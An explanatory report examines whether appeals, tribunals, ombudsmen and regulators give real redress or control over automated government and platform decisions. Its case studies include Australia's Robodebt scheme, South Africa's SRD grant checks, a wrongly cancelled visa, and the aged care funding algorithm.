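# Whether after-the-fact review of AI decisions gives real redress or control

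## What after-the-fact review is and what it is for

After-the-fact review is the examination of a decision or act after it has taken effect, by someone able to question it. Old forms include appeals against a refused pension, complaints to an ombudsman and inquiries into plane crashes. Automated systems now refuse benefits, suspend accounts, overrule professionals and act on other people's computers, and the same institutions do much of the reviewing. Some of these systems learn their behaviour from data, like most of what people now call AI, while others apply rules that a programmer wrote.

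In a hypothetical case, a woman who sells used bicycle parts through an online marketplace changes banks. That night the marketplace's fraud software matches her new account number to a pattern typical of stolen identities and suspends her shop. She gets an email about a breach of the terms of service. She presses the appeal button, explains that she changed banks and attaches a letter from the new one. Nine days later the marketplace replies that it has reviewed her account and restored it. She has lost nine days of sales, and she cannot tell from the reply whether a person read the letter or whether the same thing will happen the next time she changes her details.

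The suspension was an intervention, an act by which an automated system changes what happens. Her appeal led to internal reconsideration, a second look by the organisation that made the decision. If an employee lifted the suspension, a human overrode the machine, replacing its result with another. Redress means putting right the harm to the person affected, through reversal, payment or apology. She got her shop back, but this was only partial redress because nobody paid for the lost sales. Control means changing how the system behaves in later cases, and there is no sign in the story that the marketplace changed anything.

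### Deciding alone and overruling a person

The fraud software decided alone, before any employee had formed a view of the bicycle seller, so whoever reviews the case has no earlier human judgement to go back to and has to form one. Other systems replace a decision that a person has already made, so a reviewer can compare the two. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The government dropped the algorithm's grades within days and could use the teachers' grades instead, which may have been generous but were already on record.

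When a machine overrides a person, the harm can be impossible to undo. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and pilots struggled to override it. Two fatal crashes followed in 2018 and 2019. The most a review can do afterward is establish the cause, prevent a third crash and help the families get compensation.

Some systems fall between the two kinds because they recommend a decision and a person signs it. Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an audit that the EDPS cites. That figure could mean that officers defer to the tool or that the tool is usually right. The EDPS says organisations should treat a system as if it ran on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

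### Who reviews, and what they can order

Most disputes begin with internal reconsideration. The organisation can reverse the decision, pay compensation, apologise and rewrite the software, but the employee who answers the appeal may only have the power to reverse the decision. De Gregorio and Demková (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, describe internal complaint systems as fast and easy to access, but opaque and unaccountable in their results.

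In merits review, a tribunal decides the case afresh and can substitute its own decision. This suits disputes over facts, such as whether a claimant earned the income that an automated system attributed to her. The tribunal's order usually applies only to that case, so an agency can lose and keep applying the same rule to everyone else.

Courts mostly conduct judicial review, which tests whether a decision was lawful and usually sends an unlawful one back for the organisation to make again. They can also award damages in a suitable claim and suspend a decision's effect while the review goes on, which is called interim relief. Some courts review decisions more thoroughly than others. When people in the EU challenge a data protection authority's ruling on their complaint, the court must be able to examine every relevant question of fact and law, according to a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court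 of Justice reported by De Gregorio and Demková.

An ombudsman investigates complaints of bad administration, generally free of charge. The ombudsman usually recommends a remedy, such as an apology, a payment or a change of procedure. Public bodies often comply, though in many systems they can refuse.

A regulator enforces the law across a whole sector and can fine an organisation or order it to stop a practice. In data protection, the regulator cannot award compensation, so a complainant who wants it has to go to court. De Gregorio and Demková write that these regulators have too few staff for their workload and so often pick "strategic cases".

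An incident investigator reconstructs how something went wrong. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been distracted and that Uber's design had not done enough to ensure that she kept watch. The board makes recommendations, but it cannot compensate anyone or order a company to redesign its product. It does, however, look for causes beyond the person closest to the accident, which courts and tribunals often don't do.

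All of these reviewers face new problems when software made the decision. Alshehri (2026), in *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in The UK Administrative Justice*, studied documents on the practice of British review bodies and sorted their difficulties into lack of transparency, gaps in regulation and reviewers' lack of expertise. This typology does not show how often each difficulty defeats a case.

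### Redress without control, and the reverse

Suppose the marketplace suspends 10,000 accounts in a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly suspended sellers, 100 appeal. So do 50 fraudsters. Staff restore 80 accounts, all of them belonging to honest sellers. The overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, is 80 out of 150, or 53%. That looks like a vigorous appeals process. The corrected share, meaning the share of all wrong decisions, contested or not, that review puts right, is 80 out of 1,000:

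corrected share = share of wrong decisions that people contest × share of those that the reviewer reverses = 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%

Better reviewers can do little about this. Even if staff had caught every error put before them, the corrected share would have risen only to 10%. But if someone had noticed that half of the mistaken suspensions followed a change of bank, and had fixed the rule responsible, there would have been 500 fewer wrong suspensions the next year, including among people who would never have appealed. The 80 sellers got redress in either case, but only fixing the rule counts as control. Appeals staff who close each file separately have no particular reason to find the faulty rule.

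Control can also come without redress. A regulator may fine the marketplace and make it change the software while the bicycle seller gets nothing for her nine days. Auditing can have a similar result. When an agency makes too many decisions to check each one, staff may examine a sample afterwards, which can expose a fault in the system. But the EDPS points out that people outside the sample may live with unnoticed errors and have no immediate route to redress.

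### The legal minimum in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it.

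When a decision rests on consent or contract, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing), to express a point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, as would be the case for most automated decisions by public authorities, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" and leaves their content to that law. For automated decisions by the police, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires the authorising law to provide at least a right to human intervention, but does not list the rights to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

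"Human intervention" could mean very little, so in 2017 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines on it. *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from the European research project PANELFIT, repeats their requirement that the reviewer have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The reviewer should also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything added by the person the decision affects. An employee who reran the fraud software and forwarded the result to the bicycle seller would meet neither requirement.

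*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), distinguishes human involvement before a decision from intervention after it. If someone takes a real part before the decision, it is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to it. If someone steps in afterwards, that is the safeguard of Article 22(3). An organisation therefore has a motive to involve a person nominally before the decision to avoid having to provide human intervention afterwards, which is why the guidelines require earlier involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The Court of Justice has since brought some credit scores under Article 22 even though a lender makes the final decision.

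Article 22(3) guarantees only internal reconsideration, because the human intervention comes from the controller. To get an independent review, the person affected must complain to a data protection authority or sue. Article 22(3) doesn't require the controller to suspend the decision in the meantime, or to correct the system if the person turns out to be right.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed new wording for it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Domínguez de Olazábal, a campaigner at European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that a company could then justify automation by the way it had designed its own service. Governments had doubts too. An early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, would have removed the change, as the German news site netzpolitik.org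 reported in *Datenschutz-Reform*. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament start only when Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and the present Article 22 applies until the two agree.

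The Commission's package would also give organisations more grounds to refuse people's requests for their own data, which is often the only evidence someone challenging a decision can get. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, netzpolitik.org reports that Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the amendments to four past workplace cases and concluded that workers would have found it harder to prove what had happened to them. This is a legal judgement about cases that actually turned out differently, and the Council's early draft would have narrowed the new grounds considerably.

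### Oversight before a decision and review after it

The EDPS calls human oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement is more than a formality and improves the quality of the system's decisions. Oversight is "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. Both definitions also apply to after-the-fact review, but the EDPS wrote them mainly for the stage it considers most consequential, real-time oversight, when an operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

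By the time a reviewer examines a decision, the harm has begun, so reversing the decision may not be enough. The reviewer also sees mostly contested cases, whereas an operator may watch every case. But a tribunal can take weeks over a file that an operator would have had seconds for, it can hear the person affected, and it can be outside the organisation whose decision it examines.

People who write about these systems disagree more about how much to rely on after-the-fact review than about whether it is useful. The EDPS wants unlawful systems banned "rather than remedied through after-the-fact human intervention". It also quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that later remedies are not enough on their own when the harm is vast and perhaps irreversible. She still wants them strengthened so that they cover systems as well as single decisions. Her position seems sounder, because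 a system can be banned only after someone has found the fault, and with many systems the first people to find it are those it has harmed.

The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* defines oversight more broadly, as measures that limit harm "during and after" a system's operation, including accessible appeals.

### Eight questions for every case

According to research that the EDPS adopts, oversight works only if the operator has a means of intervening, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions all concern the overseer, but after-the-fact review also depends on the person affected, on timing and on what the organisation does next, so it has to be judged against more conditions.

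1. Does the person learn of the decision? People do not always know that software has decided about them, and a bare result like the seller's email is not much better. Reasons let a person judge whether a challenge is worth the trouble, and they let a court do its work.

2. Can they start a review? De Gregorio and Demková report that individuals rarely use their GDPR rights, partly because of the cost, and that civil society organisations started most of the prominent cases.

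3. Does the reviewer see the evidence? The AP gives the example of an algorithm that draws a wrong conclusion from an empty address field, when the field is empty because the person's address is confidential for their protection. A reviewer with only the algorithm's data could easily repeat the mistake. With learned systems the reason for a result may itself be obscure. In a 2022 case on the screening of air passengers, the Court of Justice warned that such opacity could deprive people of an effective remedy.

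4. Is the reviewer independent and competent? The two can pull apart. The marketplace's engineers understand the fraud software and work for the marketplace, while a judge has the opposite strengths.

5. How hard does the reviewer look? One reviewer checks that the software followed its rule, another whether the rule was lawful, a third whether this seller committed fraud. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make any of these shallower than it looks on paper, and experimenters have measured by how much.

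6. Can the reviewer change the result? From 2014 to 2019 Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them to.

7. Does the change come in time? Nine days cost the bicycle seller some income. For someone without savings, or without medical care, the same nine days could do harm that no later reversal undoes, unless interim relief holds the decision back.

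8. Does the system change afterwards? The EDPS's checklist calls for an analysis of root causes after failures and for users' feedback to flow into retraining or updates. If a system needs frequent human correction to avoid harm, the EDPS treats that as a defect in the design, and would keep the system out of use until its makers have dealt with it.

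## Robodebt and other government systems where appeals left the error in place

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that recovered supposed welfare overpayments from 2015 to 2020. It was unlawful, and members of an independent tribunal said so years before it ended. People who appealed often won, but the government kept calculating everyone else's debts the same way. The software applied a fixed rule chosen by officials and did not learn from data, so an opaque model did not cause the failure.

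### How the scheme produced debts

Many Australians on benefits also do part-time or casual work. They report their income every fortnight because that fortnight's benefit depends on it. The tax office's record shows only the total an employer paid someone and the period it covered. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

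Suppose a café employs a student for a whole year but gives her shifts only in the first half. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in a fortnight (the real rates were different).

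averaged income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

benefit allowed at that income = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$100 a fortnight

alleged overpayment = 13 × (500 − 100) = A$5,200

The scheme also charged a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the demand to A$5,720, but the student owes nothing. Her annual income and all her reports are correct to the dollar, but the software has moved half her earnings into months when she had none. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, so the error fell on people with irregular earnings, such as students and casual workers.

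The government asked people to explain the discrepancy. If someone did not reply, or officials were not satisfied with the explanation, the government assumed it had overpaid them and raised a debt. It took money out of current benefits, sent debt collectors after people who did not respond and often seized tax refunds. Under the older system, a compliance officer had looked at the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, and most cases went through online without any human involvement.

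This description comes from *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a lecture by the judge who was then president of the tribunal that heard the appeals. The law let the department use averaging only as a last resort in very rare circumstances, and nothing justified the fee. In-house lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing the law.

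### Why the tribunal's rulings changed so little

Someone who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which conducted merits review in two tiers. At the first tier, a member heard the applicant in private, normally with no one from the department present, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask for a second review, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

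Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, heard one of the first-tier cases in March 2017. He required the department to make submissions on particular questions of law and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend. In its written submissions, the department did not answer two of his questions or address whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the debt aside because averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or give rise to a debt in law.

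He ruled against the scheme four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In September 2017 he learned that the tribunal would not renew his position after almost 40 years. Catherine Holmes, who later led the public inquiry into Robodebt, found too little evidence to infer that he and others had lost their positions as part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

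Other first-tier members shared Carney's doubts. Between 2016 and 2022, they made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. Among the decisions that took a position, 79% went against the department, which would suggest an effective tribunal if it were an overturn rate. But the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued the day the inquiry reported, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Even if each of the 431 decisions had cleared a different person's debt, the tribunal would have helped fewer than one in a thousand victims.

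A first-tier ruling settled one person's debt but set no precedent, so another tribunal member could still accept averaging in a later case. Later applicants could not cite the ruling because they had no way to read it. Only the department had all the rulings, and in later cases it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's decision. Kyrou says it should have done so under its "model litigant" obligations, which require the government to behave fairly in legal disputes.

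Nobody told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the adverse rulings, although the secretary had a legal duty to have regard to relevant ones. Elizabeth Bundy ran internal reviews, where people asked the department to reconsider its decisions before they went to the independent tribunal. She admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

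The department did not appeal the first-tier decisions. Its lawyers had concluded that they contained no error of law, which should have been a reason to stop averaging. Instead, the department rejected the members' reasoning and continued, on the ground that not every member had ruled against it. Losing a published appeal could have cost the department every debt based on averaging, rather than the single debt lost in a first-tier decision. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

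Holmes's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the department had been able to continue because the tribunal's decisions against it were not published, and the department did not bring them to the attention of applicants or the tribunal in other cases. This seems right, but secrecy alone does not explain the outcome, because the department knew what the rulings said and could have changed the software. Publication would have worked by letting other people put pressure on the department.

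### What ended Robodebt, and what people got back

The pressure eventually came from a lawsuit by Deanna Amato, who had received a study allowance some years earlier and challenged her debt with the help of a legal aid organisation. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that there had been no valid basis for the demand. Carney had identified much the same flaw two years and eight months earlier: averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. Unlike his finding, the declaration was public and came from a court. The scheme closed in June 2020.

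The government later refunded people who had never appealed. When he approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from about 381,000 of them. His count covers debts based on averaging and is lower than the prime minister's count of victims. The government repaid the money and dropped the remaining claims. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

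Lawyers later reopened the class action, using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered about what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. This redress was unusually broad because it reached people who had never challenged anything. It also came late, after some people had lived with a false debt for years. Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public* notes that the scheme was linked to suicides.

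### The inquiry's remedies

The Royal Commission described the tribunal, the government's own lawyers, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that might have prevented the scheme from continuing "but did not or could not". Several of its recommendations concern how rulings reach the people who run a system. It recommended that agencies have a way to identify first-tier cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish such decisions. It also recommended that staff stop recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. Debtors would then get something close to interim relief without having to ask for it.

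The Commission also called for a clear route to review of automated decisions, plain explanations of them on departmental websites, and access to business rules and algorithms for independent experts. It asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. An auditor could have found the averaging fault without waiting for anyone to appeal. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

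Parliament replaced the tribunal in October 2024 with the Administrative Review Tribunal. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for government policy or administration, and it can compel an agency to attend. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and can refer important cases to a senior panel. Other members must take the panel's decisions into account in similar cases.

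Kyrou is confident that these changes, together with a revived council that oversees administrative law, would prevent another Robodebt. He thinks the tribunal would have dealt with the scheme by March 2017 at the latest. He may be right, though he was assessing his own institution. His scenario also depends on a senior member spotting the pattern and the president picking a suitable case. He acknowledges that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle. An agency could still quietly accept losses in individual cases, though it would have less room to do so than before.

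### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

The Australian tribunal's rules at least allowed Carney to question whether the software's figure proved anything. South Africa set up an appeal process in which this was much harder.

The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for working-age adults who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month to people with an income of R624 or less. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala described how the system worked and found much of it unconstitutional.

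People had to apply online, declare their income and answer a questionnaire. The social security agency then compared their details with government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not keep them up to date, and people stayed on a scheme's list after they had stopped receiving anything from it.

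A second, fully automated check went through the applicant's bank, and its result took precedence if it conflicted with the databases. It counted all the money that had entered the account that month, whatever it was for. If a cousin with no bank account had R700 in wages paid into an applicant's account, the applicant would be over the limit even with no income of their own.

Rejected applicants had 90 days to appeal online to a body called the Independent Tribunal, whose members the minister appointed. Regulation 6(c) barred appellants from submitting any evidence or information they had not given the agency when they applied. But the application form did not let them upload anything beyond what it asked for. An applicant therefore could not include a letter from the cousin in her application, which meant she could not submit it on appeal either.

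Twala found that the agency relied on the information in the original application throughout the appeal. He did not explicitly find that the tribunal ran the same database and bank checks again. Whether it did may have made little difference to the appellant, since she had no way of showing that the first check had gone wrong.

The National Treasury had defended the automated checks by arguing that a grant this large needed protection against fraud and waste, and that appeals would deal with people the checks wrongly excluded. Twala accepted the need for safeguards, but the government's lawyers conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should allow new evidence. A thorough review would have made the error-prone checks easier to defend, but the rules prevented one. Twala also doubted that a wider appeal would be enough, because people without food would still have to wait for it.

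At a later hearing, the organisations told the court that the databases wrongly excluded 33% of people and that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These are one side's figures. If roughly a third of refusals were wrong, and people who appealed were no less deserving than others, an appeal process that could detect mistakes should have found in their favour far more than 1% of the time. The 99% rejection rate doesn't prove much alone, since most appeals could have had no merit.

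Another estimate, from Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, is that about half of the people the grant is meant for are excluded. The researchers work for the institute that brought the case, and their figure covers everyone who misses out, including people who never applied.

On 23 January 2025 Twala declared the database and bank checks invalid and limited "income" to money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He ordered the government to accept applications at the agency's offices and to plan for increases in the grant and the income limit. He also struck "not" from regulation 6(c), so that an appellant "may" submit new evidence. He concluded that the government had meant the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. If that is correct, better feedback from appeals would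 not have fixed the system, because the people running it wanted fewer recipients.

None of this has taken effect yet, because the government appealed the judgment instead of carrying it out, as Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) explains. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November. According to Daily Maverick (2026), documents obtained by the campaign group Open Secrets show that the agency contracted six banks to conduct means tests from 1 March 2025, five weeks after Twala's decision, until 31 July 2027.

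The delay has also held up a permanent basic income scheme. The social development department says it has finished its work on the scheme, but the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment. The existing grant continues until March 2028. While the appeal runs, the government does not have to apply the ruling, and applicants wrongly refused by the bank check have to manage without the money.

### The cancelled visa of "Mr D"

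In the third case the individual had won, the government had a record of his victory, and software treated that record as a defeat.

*What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a report by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the investigation of a single complaint. Mr D, as the Ombudsman calls him, was a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children. He had applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa while he waited. When the Department of Home Affairs refused the protection visa, he appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which also heard the Robodebt appeals. Its General Division set the refusal aside and sent his application back for the department to reconsider.

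Another division of the tribunal was dealing with his family's applications, and three months later it sent his wife's back as well. It said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's because the General Division had already decided it. The department recorded the finding of no jurisdiction but not the reason for it.

That entry caused the department's system to cancel his bridging visa automatically in October 2023, under a rule for people who had not applied for review in accordance with the law. Mr D had applied lawfully and won, so the cancellation was unlawful. The software had applied the rule correctly to the recorded data, so a reviewer who checked only whether the program worked as designed would have found nothing wrong.

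Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. Officials told him that Mr D should make a fresh application. They then rejected that application as invalid, saying he had no valid visa application awaiting a decision. This was wrong, because the tribunal had sent one back to them. They rejected a second application because nobody had revoked the cancellation, although the department could have revoked it and already had all the information it needed to see that it should.

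By then Mr D's employer had suspended him because of the cancellation, and the family had no income. He and his wife told the department this, and he complained several times, pointing out the tribunal's ruling. The department replied that it could not review a decision after making it, and told him to stop lodging new complaints. After more than two months, it granted him a bridging visa on his third application. It told him that it had corrected his visa status and trusted that this resolved the matter. It did not explain what had gone wrong, apologise, or mention a government scheme that compensates people for defective administration.

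Automation bias may have played a part, but the officials' reasons look at least as much like ordinary bureaucratic procedure. They treated the cancellation as settled and, on that basis, asked whether each new application met the formal requirements. Nobody seems to have been responsible for asking whether the cancellation itself was right.

The Ombudsman recommended apologies for the cancellation and the two refusals, information about compensation, and prompt handling of any claim. The department agreed to all of this and to a review of how it records tribunal and court decisions. In the sixth recommendation, the Ombudsman asked the department to examine why the correction took so long and whether it had enough safeguards on automated decisions. The department said it agreed, but promised only to review the "action taken in response to the error", which may or may not include the safeguards.

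One complaint cannot show how often this happens, but software has failed to reflect decisions in similar ways elsewhere. In Britain, tribunals often recommend that a disabled claimant not be reassessed for a set number of years. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the legal reform charity JUSTICE, reports that people told the charity the benefits system sent automated reassessment notices early because it did not take the tribunal's decision into account. Officials did not check the notices until the last minute.

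Changing the law can also fail to change the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that an Australian system kept automatically cancelling jobseekers' payments from April 2022 to July 2024 without the oversight that an amended law required. If a program can run as before for two years after Parliament changes the rules, it is not surprising that a tribunal ruling on one person's case often has no effect on it.

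Robodebt is the clearest example here of a correct ruling that did not help other people affected by the same error. The South African appeal could do little more than repeat the first check, and Mr D's reviewers would not look at his case. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others. If the tribunal had published Carney's ruling in 2017, other debtors could have used it. But published rulings would not have let South African appellants submit bank statements in their own cases, and the officials who turned Mr D away already had his ruling on file.

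## Australia's aged care algorithm, which assessors cannot override

Terry Carney could rule against Robodebt because the law did not support the government's calculation. In Australian aged care, the law may require the calculation, which would leave a reviewer in a weaker position. Older people who want help at home talk to an assessor, and software then converts the assessor's answers into a funding level and a priority for receiving it. Since November 2025, assessors have been unable to change either result, even when they think it is clinically wrong.

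### From the interview to the money

The money comes from Support at Home, a programme that pays for services such as nursing, personal care and cleaning so that more people can stay out of nursing homes. It began on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act.

During the interview, the assessor completes the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about the person's physical, cognitive and social needs. The IAT combines 11 established assessment scales, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Assessors can enter answers directly in an online portal, use an app that uploads them later, or fill in a paper copy and enter it afterwards (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 6*, 2026).

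One algorithm then uses the answers to place the person in one of eight funding levels. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes it as "rules-based". The aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that the assessment system contained no artificial intelligence, AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports. Another algorithm sets a priority category, such as medium or high, which affects how long the person waits. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has also automated the allocation of funded places and the order in which people get them, according to its *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025). Assessors still help draw up the support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits the software has set, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* notes.

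Adjacent levels differ by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The amounts below applied from 1 November 2025 and come from *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a page by Mable, a private care company.

| Level | Funding per year | Increase at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A$10,731 | A$5,303 |
| 2 | A$16,034 | A$5,931 |
| 3 | A$21,966 | A$7,731 |
| 4 | A$29,696 | A$10,001 |
| 5 | A$39,697 | A$8,417 |
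| 6 | A$48,114 | A$10,034 |
| 7 | A$58,148 | A$19,958 |
| 8 | A$78,106 | none |

Suppose the software puts a man with dementia on level 4, but his assessor thinks he needs level 5. The difference is worth about A$192 a week in care. Previously, someone could have changed the result by hand. Now the assessor has to tell him that the result stands and that he can ask for a review.

### What the reviews changed

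The department received 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous year, and had finalised 606 of them by early June 2026. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, according to Aged Care Guide. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes account for 541 of the finalised requests, leaving 65 unexplained.

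share changed, of those decided on the merits = 132 ÷ (92 + 132) = 59%

share changed, of all those finalised = 132 ÷ 606 = 22%

The 59% covers only people who asked for a review, so it does not show how often the algorithm gets funding wrong overall. These people have usually seen some reason to think the result is a mistake, and some send in new medical evidence. The categories also do not distinguish a mistake in the assessor's answers from a bad result based on correct answers. Still, reviewers who change more than half of the decisions they examine are finding real errors, and some people with similar errors probably never asked for a review.

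Reviews probably corrected very few of the wrong results. The department says assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, they completed well over 100,000 in the first seven months of the new system, and fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. Nobody can calculate the share of errors that were corrected, because nobody has measured how many results were wrong. But even if only one in twenty were wrong, the 132 changed decisions would be about 2% of the errors.

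The 215 withdrawals could include people who gave up, people who got what they wanted another way and people who died. The large number without standing may be due to the rules for applying. The department's form, My Aged Care's *Request for an Internal Review of a Decision*, is for the older person or a "registered supporter" whom that person has asked for help, and the deadline is 28 days after notice of the decision. A daughter who writes on her mother's behalf without registering could easily be ineligible.

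### Correcting the answers or correcting the result

The level given to the man with dementia could be too low for two reasons. He may have told the assessor that he washes and dresses himself when his wife wasn't there to correct him, and the assessor recorded what he said. A reviewer could correct that answer, run the algorithm again and get level 5. Or every answer may be right, but the algorithm gives too little weight to his combination of problems, such as wandering at night when his wife is too frail to go after him. Running the algorithm again would still produce level 4, so only a reviewer who can depart from it could help him.

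The Aged Care Act appears to give reviewers that freedom. Under the version in force from 1 November 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), an internal reviewer can affirm a decision, vary it or substitute a new one. An applicant who is still unhappy can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that heard the Robodebt appeals. The department must also change a funding level if the assessment was inaccurate or the decision was "for any other reason, incorrect", and it may replace any computer decision that is "not correct". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's public guide, *Automating administrative processes*, says officials "can always override" an incorrect automated action.

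The Act requires the department to set funding levels according to the Aged Care Rules, which the minister makes, and allows the Rules to specify methods that the department "must follow". A reviewer's new decision has effect as if the department had made it under the same provision, so the reviewer presumably has to apply the same Rules when deciding whether a funding level is incorrect. The tribunal would too. It can depart from government policy when there is good reason, but it has to apply legislation, including the Rules.

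If the Rules require the algorithm to set the level, level 4 is legally correct for the man with dementia, however badly it fits him, and a reviewer could only correct the assessment answers and run the algorithm again. If the algorithm is only the department's way of applying broader criteria, a reviewer could apply those criteria directly and arrive at level 5.

It is not clear which of these is right. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) include criteria for the home support levels and a definition of "home support compounding factors". Under the Act, these factors come from a person's assessment results and help to establish the level, which suggests that at least part of the calculation has the force of law. But more than a year after the minister made the Rules in September 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that public information still did not adequately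 explain how answers turn into results. That finding would be odd if the Rules set out the whole algorithm. Any part of the method that exists only in the department's software should bind a reviewer less.

The department's own account may be unreliable. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Ombudsman Iain Anderson wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework".

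The 132 changed decisions fit either reading, because reviewers could have reached all of them by correcting answers to the questionnaire. In an example from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviewing decisions*, Margaret, who is 78 and has had several falls, sends in new medical records and a letter from her doctor, and the reviewer raises her priority from medium to high. This example also fits either reading, because new evidence about falls would change the questionnaire answers.

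Recent political developments suggest that reviewers are bound by the algorithm's result, or at least that most people involved believe they are. The government is building a special route for cases in which the result does not fit the person. It would need this route less if ordinary internal reviewers could already replace the result with their clinical judgement.

### Obstacles to a simple correction

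Even a review that only corrects answers can be hard to use. The notice of a funding level must state the level, when it takes effect and how to ask for reconsideration. The Act does not require the notice to include reasons, though it requires them for several other kinds of decision. The man with dementia would learn that he was on level 4, but not that the assessor had recorded him as able to wash himself. He would get reasons only after an internal review, when the Act requires them.

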